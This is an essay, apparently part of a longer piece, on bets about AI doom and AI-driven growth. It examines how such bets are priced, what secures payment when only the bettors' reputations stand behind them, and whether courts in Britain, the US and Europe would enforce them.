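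A commenter objected that money might be worth most if a decent policy passed, or narrowly failed, and there was more work to do. If excellent policies passed, the danger would be over and there would be little left to fund. If nothing came close to passing, humanity would be doomed and money couldn't help. The commenter wasn't sure which side of a moratorium bet a pessimist should take.

Lermen was thinking of money to live on, while the commenter was thinking of money for reducing risk. Lermen's bet makes sense for someone who wants to spend the winnings on a longer life. Someone who plans to donate them has a harder calculation, and might even want to bet against the moratorium. Another commenter complained that a $100 bet on a moratorium offers everyone else a $100 reward for blocking it, and uses money that could have gone to the campaign. The second objection is stronger, because $100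 is too small a reward to matter much but would still help the campaign.

Policy bets are also a poor way to convince people that pessimists are sincere. Ana's 15 cents could mean that she fears extinction, that she thinks Congress is about to act, or both.

### Shorting the market

People can take up Cowen's challenge without finding a private counterparty. He thinks those who expect AI to end in disaster should short the stock market, which means arranging to profit if share prices fall. He considers several replies to this poor, including that nobody can cash in if the world ends suddenly and that nobody knows when it will end. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Tabarrok, he tells them to buy puts. A put is an option to sell at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value when the market falls. Cowen thinks people's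 shorts reveal what they really believe, and he isn't impressed by those who hold AI shares instead, because they can be completely wrong and still earn a normal return for the risk.

The usual answer is that the market may do very well before anything goes wrong. Matthew Yglesias reported in his newsletter Slow Boring that people worried about AI mostly give him bullish investment advice. Buying Nvidia had paid off for him, and taking a job at Anthropic for the stock would have too. A 2024 essay from the blog Model Thinking, which Climateer Investing reposted in 2025 as *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?*, makes a similar case for owning AI shares.

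Some of the people Yglesias knows go further and recommend index-fund call options that pay only if the market rises a lot. These should partly satisfy Cowen, because the buyer loses the whole price if no boom comes. But they are bets that AI will be powerful, and Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* objects that nobody making this kind of bet is betting on the "deadly" part.

Whether a pessimist should buy puts depends on whether a crash would come before the catastrophe. Suppose a one-year put costs $2 and pays $40 in a crash, so it breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5%. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone this year, a 60% chance that it will push share prices up, and a 30% chance of an ordinary year, which carries a 5% risk of a crash. If extinction comes without warning, the put has only a 1.5% chance of paying her, so she shouldn't buy it. If half of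 the extinctions follow a crash that leaves her time to spend the money, that chance rises to 6.5% and the put is worth buying.

Cowen can reasonably ask why there would be no warning. Strange Loop Canon points out that someone who stays out of the market has to believe both that they are right and that they can't persuade anyone else in time. If enough investors came to agree with them, prices would fall before the catastrophe did any damage. This is a good argument against people who expect the evidence to become overwhelming, but a weaker one against those who expect AI to hide its intentions or investors to keep making money until the end.

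Hedging against a distant disaster is also expensive. One essayist looked for a hedge against a disaster 4 to 20 years away and found nothing suitable. Long-dated puts cost too much, and a fund that holds medium-term futures on market volatility had lost 90% of its value in about five years. Even the Covid crash only returned the fund to its value from about three and a half years earlier.

Extinction would make every financial asset worthless at once. In a 2008 essay, Peter Thiel imagined a share that would be worth $100 if civilization survived and nothing if it didn't. If the chance of survival is one in ten, the share should cost about $10 today, but anyone alive to sell it gets $100. A government bond that promises $100 on the same date should also fall to $10, so an investor choosing between them can ignore the risk.

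Andrews and Farboodi derive the general rule that the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on outcomes in which money still has value. Someone who sells bonds to buy puts is therefore betting on a crash that people survive. Fear of extinction should instead affect the choice between spending now and saving for later, and therefore the interest rate.

### Interest rates and what investors expect

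Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online post that hopes or fears of imminent transformative AI should raise real interest rates. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either such AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They developed the theory further in an academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

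In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is the sum of people's impatience, the growth rate of consumption and the yearly chance of extinction. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year would raise it to 31%, while a 10% yearly risk of extinction would raise it from 3% to 13%.

Actual rates are far below that. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. He thought this meant that investors did not generally expect 30% growth in the near future, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5%.

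Rates have risen further since. The 30-year real yield was around 3% in August (Robertson, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). The 10-year real yield reached 2.92% on November 16, up from 2.63% ten days earlier (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026).

Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, reported that a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be anticipating an AI productivity boom. But corporate borrowing to build AI data centers can also raise interest rates. Robertson found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double the total for all of 2025. Governments were also borrowing heavily.

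When AI shares fell in early November on worries about tighter rules for data centers, long-term yields hardly moved. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as a sign that government deficits had pushed yields up. One week is weak evidence, but a longer study also casts doubt on the idea that AI raised them. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, roughly the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but in the three-day windows around major AI releases it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. They attribute about a fifth of the rise to news about government budgets and call the rest a puzzle.

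This fits the drop in bond yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around model releases. But Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fell around releases of closed models, which companies keep to themselves. An average over both could therefore hide much of the reaction.

The theory has also become less certain. In a newer model by Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The gains can go mainly to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less. Maresca's earlier model had rates of 10–16%, so whether AGI raises or lowers interest rates depends on who gets the gains.

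Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth consists of. People have less reason to save if AI mostly gives them more of what they already buy, but they may want to save more if it lets them buy something new, such as another 30 years of healthy life.

Corporate spending suggests more optimism about AI than bonds do. The five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about twice that in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) argues that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. The paper's model implies that expected growth is high but very uncertain.

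Low interest rates are still decent evidence that most investors don't expect growth of 30% a year soon. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because in the simple model a 1% yearly risk adds only one percentage point to rates, which deficits or corporate borrowing could easily hide. People who fear the worst also may not spend their savings. One critic of Chow and colleagues compared such people to a losing card player who plays as if the card that could still save the game will come.

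If an optimist considering a ten-year prepaid bet put $100 in government bonds instead, it would grow to about $133 in today's money at a real yield of 2.92%.

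## Default risk and reputation as security

The US Treasury will almost certainly pay that $133. An optimist who instead gives the $100 to a pessimist depends on one person, who in ten years may be broke, hard to find or unwilling to pay. Neither Yudkowsky nor Colbourn pledged any property to Caplan. If they lose, their main reason to pay him, apart from conscience, is that people would hear about a default.

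### When a loser has reason to pay

Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) analyzes deals that no outsider enforces, such as a long series of sales between a buyer and a supplier. Each party stops cooperating if it would gain more by stopping now than it expects to gain by carrying on, with future gains discounted for interest. A buyer who doesn't pay for one delivery saves its price but loses the profit on all the later ones.

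Someone who has lost a bet can make the same comparison. Not paying saves the sum owed, *D*, but forfeits whatever the loser could have expected to gain later from other people's trust, *V*. A loser who cares only about money pays if *V* is greater than *D*.

But a bet gives people less reason to keep their word than a series of sales does. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, adds that the victim's only recourse is to end the relationship. That threat doesn't deter Ana in a prepaid bet, because Ben has already given her everything he was going to give her. Any punishment has to come from other people, who must hear about the default, believe Ben's account and treat Ana differently afterward.

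Suppose Ana's good name is worth $3,000 a year to her for the next ten years, in work, loans and favors she would not otherwise get. At 5% interest, that is worth about $23,200 today. If there is a 60% chance that people would find out about a default and hold it against her, she would lose about $13,900 on average by defaulting. She would therefore have reason to pay a debt of $10,000 but not one of $20,000. This limit changes a lot with her circumstances.

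| Ana's situation | Largest debt she has reason to pay |
|---|---|
| Ten years in the community, 60% chance people find out | $13,900 |
| The same, but a 90% chance people find out | $20,800 |
| She plans to leave the community in two years | $3,300 |
| She expects a 30% chance of extinction every year | $3,500 |
| Nobody knows who she is | $0 |

The last three rows assume the same 60% chance where it applies. Extinction matters because Ana's reputation is worth nothing to her if she is dead. In catastrophe bets, a pessimist's reputation is therefore weaker security the more pessimistic they are. Even after the deadline passes, someone who wrongly predicted catastrophe by 2030 may still expect it in 2032, and so have little use for a good reputation when the debt is due.

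Telser's chapter opens with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should break a promise when keeping it would be against his interest. Most people would pay a debt because they owe it, so the condition is a cautious guide to how much to trust someone with. It also covers only willingness to pay, and a loser with an excellent reputation may not have the money.

### Communities that punish default

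The diamond trade in New York shows what it takes for reputation to secure large debts. Dealers routinely sell stones on credit, even though a buyer could easily disappear with them. The law would let sellers take collateral, but dealers have mostly avoided the courts. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, attributes their success to a private arbitration system that publicizes broken promises, together with close family and religious ties. Many dealers are Orthodox Jews, and those who most value life in their community would lose far more than business by running away.

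Richman found that even dealers close to retirement stay honest through their last sale because they want their children to inherit the business, which would be worth little without the family's good name.

Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky also binds heirs, but they may have less reason to pay than a dealer's daughter, who would lose her inherited place in the trade if she didn't pay her father's debts. A bettor's heirs may owe money to someone they have never heard of, in an online community they don't belong to.

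Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* describes how even the dealers have come to trust each other less in recent years and have lost confidence in the arbitration. AI bettors rely on much younger communities. LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI where many of them know each other, opened in 2009. Someone who makes a 20-year bet there is counting on people to care about the bet for longer than the forum has existed.

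### Grilo's bet with Colbourn

Colbourn's debt to Vasco Grilo depends more on reputation than either of Caplan's bets does, because it is about 40 times as large as what Colbourn owes Caplan. Grilo had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports work on AI safety, but he had come to think money was best spent on animal welfare, and he put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He therefore looked for someone very worried about AI from whom he could win money for animals, and he thought of Colbourn first. Colbourn believed that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of ending in doom.

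In 2024 Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they have to pay €20,000 in January 2028, increased in line with US consumer prices since April 2024. Grilo can take the money himself or name an organization to receive it. The two men's full names at the bottom of the agreement, in a forum post, serve as their signatures.

Grilo explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* how much trust he needed. He keeps his savings in a fund of global shares, which have historically returned about 5% a year after inflation. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, his money would have grown by a factor of

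1.05^3.67 ≈ 1.20.

Full repayment would double it, so he needed to receive an average of 1.20/2, or 60%, of what Colbourn owed him. He expected to receive 90%. He considers extinction before 2028 almost impossible, so practically all of the 40% he could afford to lose was an allowance for default.

On these figures, Grilo expected to have €8,000 more to donate, which is 90% of €20,000, minus the €10,000 he paid. His shares would have earned about €2,000, so the expected gain compared with investing the money is closer to €6,000, which is still a return of about 17% a year after inflation and the risk of default.

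The 60% comes from arithmetic, but the 90% is Grilo's judgment about Colbourn, based on what he knew about him and on information Colbourn had shared with him. Grilo doesn't seem to have relied on friendship, because Colbourn wrote in the comments that he didn't know Grilo.

Colbourn had already offered to bet up to $250,000. He said he had significant investments and could sell a rental house in the worst case. He preferred to use his public reputation as security, "which I value higher than the bet amounts," though he accepted that he couldn't expect people to take his word for it. Valuing his reputation above the stakes is Telser's condition, but a debtor who meant to default would say the same. Another reader was willing to bet up to $10,000 against Colbourn, but only if he secured the debt with something like a building.

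Colbourn's ability to pay also depends partly on his investments. He expected them to more than double if the world survived, for example through a tenth of his start-ups doing very well or a sharp rise in cryptocurrency. But start-ups and cryptocurrency can also lose most of their value in a bad year. The house makes this less worrying for a debt of €20,000.

### Would a sincere pessimist default?

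Another of Grilo's readers, Sasha, who doesn't expect AI doom, doubted that any sincere pessimist would pay. If the world is going to end in less than four years, a defaulter faces at most a couple of years of disgrace. A selfish pessimist might accept that in exchange for the money. An unselfish one has a stronger reason to default, because if humanity is almost certainly doomed and a little more money might save it, they should obviously spend everything and worry about their reputation in the unlikely event of survival. Sasha thought it would be irrational to accept such a bet from someone in that position.

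Colbourn answered that he thought the world was maybe 60% doomed, so there was a good chance he would have to live with the consequences of a default. He added that he would not default even if the figure were above 90%. He said people who burn "the commons for short term gain" are the reason there is so much risk. Earlier in the discussion, he had said that only "an immoral sociopath" would be indifferent to the disgrace.

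Grilo had considered whether Colbourn might keep the money to spend on reducing AI risk. He expected the world to look about as dangerous at the end of the bet as at the start, so he didn't think Colbourn would be much more worried by then. He also told another reader that Colbourn's altruistic motive made Grilo more confident of being paid.

Colbourn's answer is more credible than an ordinary promise because he gave it under his own name in a discussion that his critics can quote back to him. A default would also hurt the campaign he supports, since anyone who wanted to portray people worried about AI as frauds could cite the €10,000 he took for PauseAI and didn't repay. That gives an altruist a reason to pay even if he doesn't care about his own reputation.

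Grilo's answer looks weaker than it did in 2024 because AI has advanced quickly since then. In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, the last year of the bet, unless developers deliberately slow down. If Colbourn believes in January 2028 that humanity has a year left, his altruism could give him a reason to default, since giving another €20,000 to the campaign may seem far more urgent to him than paying for someone else's donation to an animal charity.

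By that date, though, Colbourn will have another creditor watching. His debt to Caplan, who writes for a large audience, falls due two years after his debt to Grilo. Grilo's 90% may be a little high, but it is well above the 60% he needs.

### The UFO bets of 2023

An anonymous member of LessWrong had made a series of bets of this size with strangers the year before, though Colbourn thought such a bet might be unprecedented. In June 2023 the member, posting as RatsWrongAboutUAP, offered to pay people immediately if they promised to pay back many times as much should some UFO sightings turn out to have an extraordinary cause, such as aliens or time travelers. The bets ran for five years. To win, the bettor needed people on LessWrong to come to believe that an extraordinary cause was more likely than not.

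The bettor soon reported paying $4,864 to nine people, and from then on asked for odds of at least 150 to 1. Yudkowsky accepted $1,000 against $150,000 and said that was as much as he cared to stake at his level of wealth. Another member confirmed receiving about $2,000 and promised $100,000 in return. Someone who took a £25 bet at 70 to 1 received the stake as a Korean dinner, and asked readers to hold them socially accountable if they lost and didn't pay.

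The bettor's account was anonymous and had no reputation to lose, so nobody could have relied on its promise to pay in 2028. Paying first removed the need for such a promise. After that, only the skeptics owed anything, and they had reputations to lose. When a reader asked why the bettor trusted what were essentially random strangers on the internet, the bettor replied that LessWrong members with a reputation were very different from random strangers, and that being cheated would be surprising but was a risk worth taking.

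Public receipts helped too. One forum member had called the offer a stunt and predicted that nobody would make a bet of any significant size. After an established member confirmed receiving the $2,000, the doubter's estimate of the probability that the offer was genuine rose from about 15% to about 70%. The receipts also created a public record of what each skeptic owed.

Reputation is weaker security for large bets, because a regular member who might well pay $1,000 to keep a forum's respect is much less likely to pay $100,000. One reader noted that some of the people making these promises probably didn't have that much money, or wouldn't in five years. Another asked what would stop someone who planned to leave LessWrong anyway from vanishing. A bettor who offered to stake $100,000 against $2,000 said that he was easy to find and had made public bets before. He also thought that nobody should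 bet more than they were willing to lose, because larger bets could lead to bad behavior.

A different member soon offered a similar three-year bet in *Yet more UFO betting*, with odds that depended on the risk of not being paid. The member wanted 150 to 1 from someone with only a credible reputation, 100 to 1 from someone who could document enough cash or similar assets, and 75 to 1 from someone who put the stake in escrow, where a third party would hold it.

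If the member thought all three offers equally good and was sure of being paid from escrow, the offers imply how likely the member thought default was. A promise of $150 is worth the same as a certain $75 if the chance of default is 50%. A promise of $100 backed by documented assets is worth the same if the chance is 25%, so the member thought the documentation removed about half of the risk. The prices that Jones suggested in 2012 for his uninsurance policy also implied about an even chance of default without collateral. Neither the member nor Jones had any defaults to count, so the two figures may agree by coincidence, but they suggest that creditors want a large discount for relying on reputation alone.

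The offer seems to have attracted little interest. Critics objected to the odds, and one noted that this member, unlike RatsWrongAboutUAP, had no history of paying anybody. The member replied that they would pay first, and that a rationalist they failed to pay could gain bragging rights by reporting it.

One reader suggested a way to keep the debts small. Each side would stake $1,000, and a random draw would decide whether the loser had to pay. A skeptic who lost would pay with a probability of 99.33%, and a UFO believer who lost would pay with a probability of 0.66%. This gives odds of about 150 to 1 while limiting any debt to $1,000, an amount that a forum reputation could plausibly secure. But it also makes the bet much smaller, since the believer would lose less than $7 on average by being wrong. Both sides would also have to trust the draw.

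### The growth bet of August 2026

Moll's bet with MacAskill on economic growth has three other participants and much larger stakes than most bets on AI. Moll proposed it on X on August 14, 2026, and the five had agreed on terms by August 16. Those who expect very fast growth have staked $60,000 in total against $240,000, which implies a 20% probability of such growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) divides the total into three bets, each at 4 to 1.

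| Expects fast growth | Stake | Doesn't | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if inflation-adjusted US economic output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter through 2033. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count by itself. If output fell by 10% and then grew by 16%, it would be only 4.4% above the old peak. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems as people.

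The bet ends as soon as official figures show a quarter that qualifies. If no quarter has qualified by early 2034, when the government publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, Moll and Ho win. If a result falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate and ignore later revisions. If they disagree about the result, or the government stops publishing the series, a neutral arbiter they have yet to choose will decide.

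The sums are in August 2026 dollars, and the loser must add inflation up to the date of payment. Each loser pays their opponent directly, except that Moll would send MacAskill's winnings to a charity. The bettors considered security but decided against it, and under the heading "No escrow" they describe the bet as an honor commitment that rests on reputation.

Tabarrok, who once called a bet a tax on bullshit, writes in *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that neither side is bullshitting, though he would side with Moll. Even if all five believe what they say, the winners will still need the losers to pay.

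They have better reason to expect this than the parties to a catastrophe bet. Whichever side loses, its members will probably still be alive, with careers and colleagues, so their reputations will still matter to them. Moll and Ho would owe money only after an extraordinary boom, when someone with investments could probably afford it more easily. A loser would also find it hard to avoid paying by disputing the result. Telser points out that the parties to a self-enforcing agreement have to judge for themselves whether somebody has broken it. A bettor who can plausibly claim to have won can refuse to pay without looking like a cheat, but official growth figures leave much less room for such a claim than opinions about UFOs do. The lack of an arbiter leaves a small gap, since a loser who wanted to delay could reject every candidate.

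Because the bet is split into pairs, nobody has to cover anyone else's default. But five-sixths of the larger stake, $200,000, depends on Ho alone. He would owe it to Albanie and Cohen, and cheating both would hurt his reputation little more than cheating one. To deter him from defaulting, his reputation therefore has to be worth more to him than the whole $200,000. Moll's only has to be worth more than $40,000, which it almost certainly is for a well-known economist.

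Private bettors have paid sums like Ho's before. The blogger Scott Alexander announced in *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 in a two-year bet on the origins of COVID, and he says everyone involved behaved honorably.

The bettors can also afford some risk of default because they disagree so strongly. Let *q* be the probability that someone on the fast-growth side assigns to winning, and let *d* be the chance that the opponent won't pay. A bettor who stakes $1 to win $4 expects to gain if

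4*q*(1 − *d*) > 1 − *q*.

Someone who puts the chance of such growth at 40% should accept the bet even with a 60% chance that the opponent won't pay. Two people whose estimates are close would have much more reason to insist on escrow.

An organization can also back a bet with its reputation. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project invites people who disagree with one of its forecasts to propose a bet. It also offers $100 to anyone who finds an error in its work, at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to its "AI 2027" scenario. A group that deals repeatedly with its critics resembles Telser's buyer and supplier more than a one-time bettor does, because a critic it fails to pay can warn the next one. But within ten years a small nonprofit can close, or its staff can be replaced. Anyone making a long bet with one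 should ask whether its members would pay personally if it no longer existed.

### Debts of honor in British betting

From 1845 until 2007, British law stopped winners from recovering gambling debts in court. People kept betting, but they had to rely on honor. At London clubs such as White's, members wrote their wagers in a book that other members could read, so anyone who didn't pay had to face people who knew about it.

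Strangers needed another form of security. Betting shops that took customers' money in advance spread rapidly through the larger English towns between 1845 and 1853. The usual explanation is that bookmakers who could no longer sue wanted to be paid first, much as RatsWrongAboutUAP's counterparties were. This protected the bookmaker, but the customer still had to trust the shop to pay out. Clapson (1989) recounts in *Popular Gambling and English Culture, c. 1845 to 1961* that the law prohibited cash betting on horses away from the racecourse from 1853 to 1960. Anyone who wanted to bet legally from elsewhere had to bet on credit, and neither side could sue.

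Bookmakers and customers could take betting disputes to the Tattersalls Committee, a panel of about half a dozen men, for a ruling. The committee had no legal power to make anyone pay, but it could get a defaulter "warned off." The Independent's *Blunt answer to turf's questions of justice* explains that a gambler under this penalty could not own or train horses or set foot on a racecourse, and that a bookmaker who worked at the track would lose his permit. This was a serious punishment for people whose work or social life revolved around racing.

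The threat had little force against anyone who didn't need the racecourse. In August 1996 Charles Robarts backed two winners at Newmarket, with £1,000 on one, £500 on the other and £250 on both to win. He had bet with SP Racing, a credit firm in Harrow, and they had had no trouble with each other while he was losing. Now he was owed £11,974.21 and couldn't collect it. He paid the committee a non-refundable £750 deposit to hear his case. Sonny Purcell, the bookmaker he had dealt with, said he was not a director of the company and therefore not liable.

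In December the committee ruled that SP Racing Ltd owed Robarts the money. Purcell replied that he was a director of SP Racing Enterprises Ltd, a different company at the same address. Wood (1996), in *Cash and clout elude punters*, thought Robarts would probably never be paid. If the company didn't pay within 21 days, the committee would find out who its directors were and recommend that the Jockey Club warn them off. But the firm did its business away from racecourses, so it could carry on anyway. Robarts could also oppose its betting license, though no magistrate had yet refused one simply because of unpaid debts.

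Robarts had a ruling in his favor from a body that everyone in racing knew, and even that may not have been enough to get him paid. Most AI bettors have less protection. No committee would hear Grilo's case, and Colbourn could keep investing and renting out his house even if everyone on the Effective Altruism Forum shunned him. But he seems to care what its members and the wider public think, whereas a betting shop in Harrow depended mainly on customers who had never heard of Robarts.

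AI bettors could copy one feature of racing's penalty. Defaulters could get it lifted by paying, so they had a reason to pay even years late. A bettor whose reputation is permanently ruined has no such reason. A public list of unpaid bets, with names removed once the debts were paid, would be cheap to run.

British horse racing stopped excluding people for not paying new gambling debts once winners could sue for the money. The British Horseracing Authority, the sport's governing body, explained in *Tattersalls Committee Removed from the Rules of Racing* (2008) that it no longer saw a need for the penalty because gambling debts had become legally recoverable on September 1, 2007. People already excluded over older debts had to stay away until they could prove that they had paid.

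## Whether a court would enforce the bet

The 2007 change in the law that made racing's old penalty unnecessary also covers private bets, so someone who wins a bet in England, Wales or Scotland can now sue for the money. Section 335 of the *Gambling Act 2005* reads: "The fact that a contract relates to gambling shall not prevent its enforcement." The Act also repealed section 18 of the Gaming Act 1845, which had made every wager "null and void." The repeal doesn't apply to bets made before it took effect, so the winner of a 20-year bet made in 2006 still couldn't collect through a court in 2026.

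A British winner also has to show that the bet was a contract. According to the official notes to the *Gambling Act 2005*, a gambling contract can fail for the same reasons as any other, such as illegality, mistake or lack of intention. Lack of intention is the most likely problem for bets between forum members, because English courts enforce an agreement only if the parties meant it to be legally binding.

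Grilo and Colbourn put their full names to exact terms, so they could probably pass this test if English law applied to their bet. Moll, MacAskill and the others would have more trouble, because they described their growth bet as an honor commitment. A judge could take this to mean that they had agreed not to sue each other. Bettors who want to be able to sue should write that the agreement is legally binding and name the country whose law applies.

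Colbourn's rental house is in Manchester, which would help Grilo because a creditor with an English judgment can ask the court for a charge over property in England. Smaller debts are cheaper to pursue because the English small-claims procedure covers most money claims up to £10,000.

### Wallace's bet with a flat-earther

Under the 1845 Act, a winner could end up without the money even if his opponent had handed it over in advance, as the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace learned from a bet about the shape of the Earth.

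John Hampden, who thought the Earth was flat, offered in a journal to bet up to £500 that no one could prove otherwise. The Law Gazette puts that at about £75,000 today. Wallace was short of money and had worked as a surveyor. He recalled showing the challenge to the geologist Charles Lyell, who told him to accept because a plain demonstration might stop "these foolish people."

The two men took more precautions than most AI bettors do. Each deposited £500 in a bank in the name of John Henry Walsh, editor of *The Field*. According to Scientific American's *Wallace's Woeful Wager*, Walsh knew neither of them and had experience deciding wagers. The written agreement set a deadline of March 15, 1870, allowed an extra month if the weather was too bad to see a man four miles away through a telescope, and canceled the bet if a death prevented a decision.

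But once the money was in place, Hampden asked for a referee of his own, and Wallace agreed. Hampden chose William Carpenter, a printer who had written a book defending the flat Earth. A Mr. Coulcher replaced Walsh as the other referee because Walsh couldn't be away from London for long. After the tests on a straight six-mile stretch of canal, Coulcher thought Wallace had proved his case, but Carpenter disagreed. The agreement let the referees appoint an umpire in that case, but Carpenter refused to take part. Everyone then agreed to leave the decision to Walsh, who ruled that Wallace had shown a curvature of about five feet.

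Hampden objected and demanded his £500 back before Walsh had paid anyone. Walsh gave Wallace the whole £1,000 anyway, so Hampden sued Walsh. In *Hampden v. Walsh* (1876), the Queen's Bench Division ordered Walsh to return Hampden's £500.

Walsh's lawyers argued that the agreement was a scientific experiment and not a wager. The judges disagreed because each man had staked money on an uncertain event, the winner was to take everything, none of the money was for the person carrying out the experiment, and the agreement used the word "wager." The agreement was therefore void, and Walsh held Hampden's money only as Hampden's agent. Hampden could take it back until Walsh paid it out, even after losing.

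The 1845 Act also barred lawsuits over money deposited on a wager, but earlier judges had read this as stopping only a winner who sued for the loser's deposit. The judges in Hampden's case followed that reading, which did not bar his claim, without saying whether they would have reached it themselves.

The decision creates a financial risk for anyone who holds the stakes of a long bet in a place where wagers are void. Suppose Ana and Ben each leave $10,000 with a friend until 2036. If Ben realizes by 2034 that he is going to lose, he can ask for his money back. If the friend ignores him and pays Ana, the friend may have to repay Ben out of their own pocket.

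The repeal of section 18 doesn't completely remove this risk in Britain. The judges added that they would have decided the same way even if the agreement hadn't been a wager, because a stakeholder is mainly the agent of the person who made the deposit. A British escrow agreement should therefore say that neither bettor can withdraw money alone.

Wallace's troubles continued long after the bet. When he later prosecuted Hampden for libel, his lawyer told the court that Hampden's attacks had made Wallace's life "hardly bearable."

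### California and Virginia

Yudkowsky lives in California, so if he didn't pay, Caplan would have to look for most of his assets there. The state's courts have refused to enforce gambling debts since the 1850s. The California Court of Appeal reaffirmed the rule in *Tak Chun Gaming Promotion Company Limited v. Long* (2023). Kevin Long, a California resident, had borrowed casino tokens worth more than US$11 million in Macau, where gambling is legal, and repaid about $1.7 million. The lender sued him in California for the other $9.9 million and lost.

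The lender argued that California now allows horse-race betting, a lottery, card clubs and tribal casinos, so the state can hardly object to gambling on moral grounds. The court replied that the rule against enforcing gambling debts also exists to discourage people from running them up, because they ruin families whether or not the gambling was legal. Nevada had the same rule, despite its casinos, until its legislature changed it by statute, which California's legislature hasn't done.

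The loan contracts remained valid, and the lender could try to enforce them elsewhere. But this may not help an AI bettor whose opponent keeps all their assets in California. In *Crockford's Club* (1988), a California court enforced an English judgment for a casino debt, but every later California court to consider the question has rejected that decision. Caplan could therefore sue Yudkowsky in London, if a court there agreed to hear the case, and still fail to collect in California.

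An older California case is much closer to a bet on AI because it concerned the timeline of a new technology. In the 1850s, a man named Fall bet a man named McNulty about whether a planned railroad between Benicia and Marysville would be finished within two years, and the state's supreme court allowed a lawsuit to recover the money. The same court recounted the case in *Gridley v. Dorn* (1880), where it refused to enforce a bet on a horse race. The judges wrote that if the question were new, they would be inclined to hold every wager invalid, and that people who bet on races must rely on "the honor and good faith of their adversaries."

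A California lawyer could reasonably argue that the railroad decision still protects serious bets about future events, and that a $200 bet between an economist and an AI researcher won't ruin anyone's family. The argument would probably fail, because the 2023 opinion describes the rule as covering all forms of gambling, legal or illegal, and doesn't mention the railroad decision.

In Virginia, where Caplan lives, the section of the state code titled *Gaming contracts void* makes a contract "utterly void" if any of the consideration is money bet "at any game, horse race, sport or pastime." A bet on the end of the world isn't a bet on any of these, so a winner could argue that the section doesn't apply.

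The criminal law is broader. *§ 18.2-325. Definitions* includes in illegal gambling a bet on "any other event the outcome of which is uncertain," and making one is a minor misdemeanor. The exception for private homes covers only games of chance. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge two people over a $100 bet about AI, but a judge who thinks making the bet was an offense has a good reason not to enforce it.

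In *Hughes v. Cole*, Virginia's supreme court refused to enforce an alleged oral agreement among North Carolina residents over a winning Virginia lottery ticket worth $9 million, though the agreement was not illegal. Virginia's code now makes an exception for contracts about sharing state lottery winnings, but not for private bets on other events.

Similarly, *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-411* voids contracts on account of money "wagered, bet or staked."

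### French, German and Swiss codes

Several European codes treat a bet as a debt of honor, which the loser may pay but courts won't enforce. Article 1965 of the French Civil Code gives the winner no right to sue. The articles after it, which the Petroff Law Firm reproduces in *Article 1965 of the French Civil Code*, make an exception for races and other physical sports. A loser who has paid voluntarily can't get the money back unless the winner cheated.

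Section 762 of the German Civil Code sets much the same rule. According to Alpmann Schmidt's *Entscheidung des Monats* (2023), a periodical for law students, a bet creates no obligation, but people who have paid cannot reclaim the payment on the ground that they did not owe it.

Putting the debt into a more official document may not make it enforceable. Under the Swiss *Code of Obligations*, reproduced on droit-bilingue.ch, the winner of a bet can't enforce a promissory note that the loser signed to cover it. Lenders also can't enforce loans or advances that they knowingly made for betting.

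France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2021), considered whether a casino could enforce a formal settlement of a gambling debt. The casino, in Cannes, had taken 14 checks from a regular customer, and his bank had returned them because his account didn't have enough money. In August 2012 he signed a settlement agreeing to pay the €170,000 he owed. When he didn't pay, the casino sued on the settlement rather than the checks. French law normally lets licensed casinos collect from their customers, but not if the debt comes from money the casino lent them to gamble with. The judges accepted that the checks had covered loans of this kind, so the casino couldn't enforce the settlement either.

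### What happens to a prepayment

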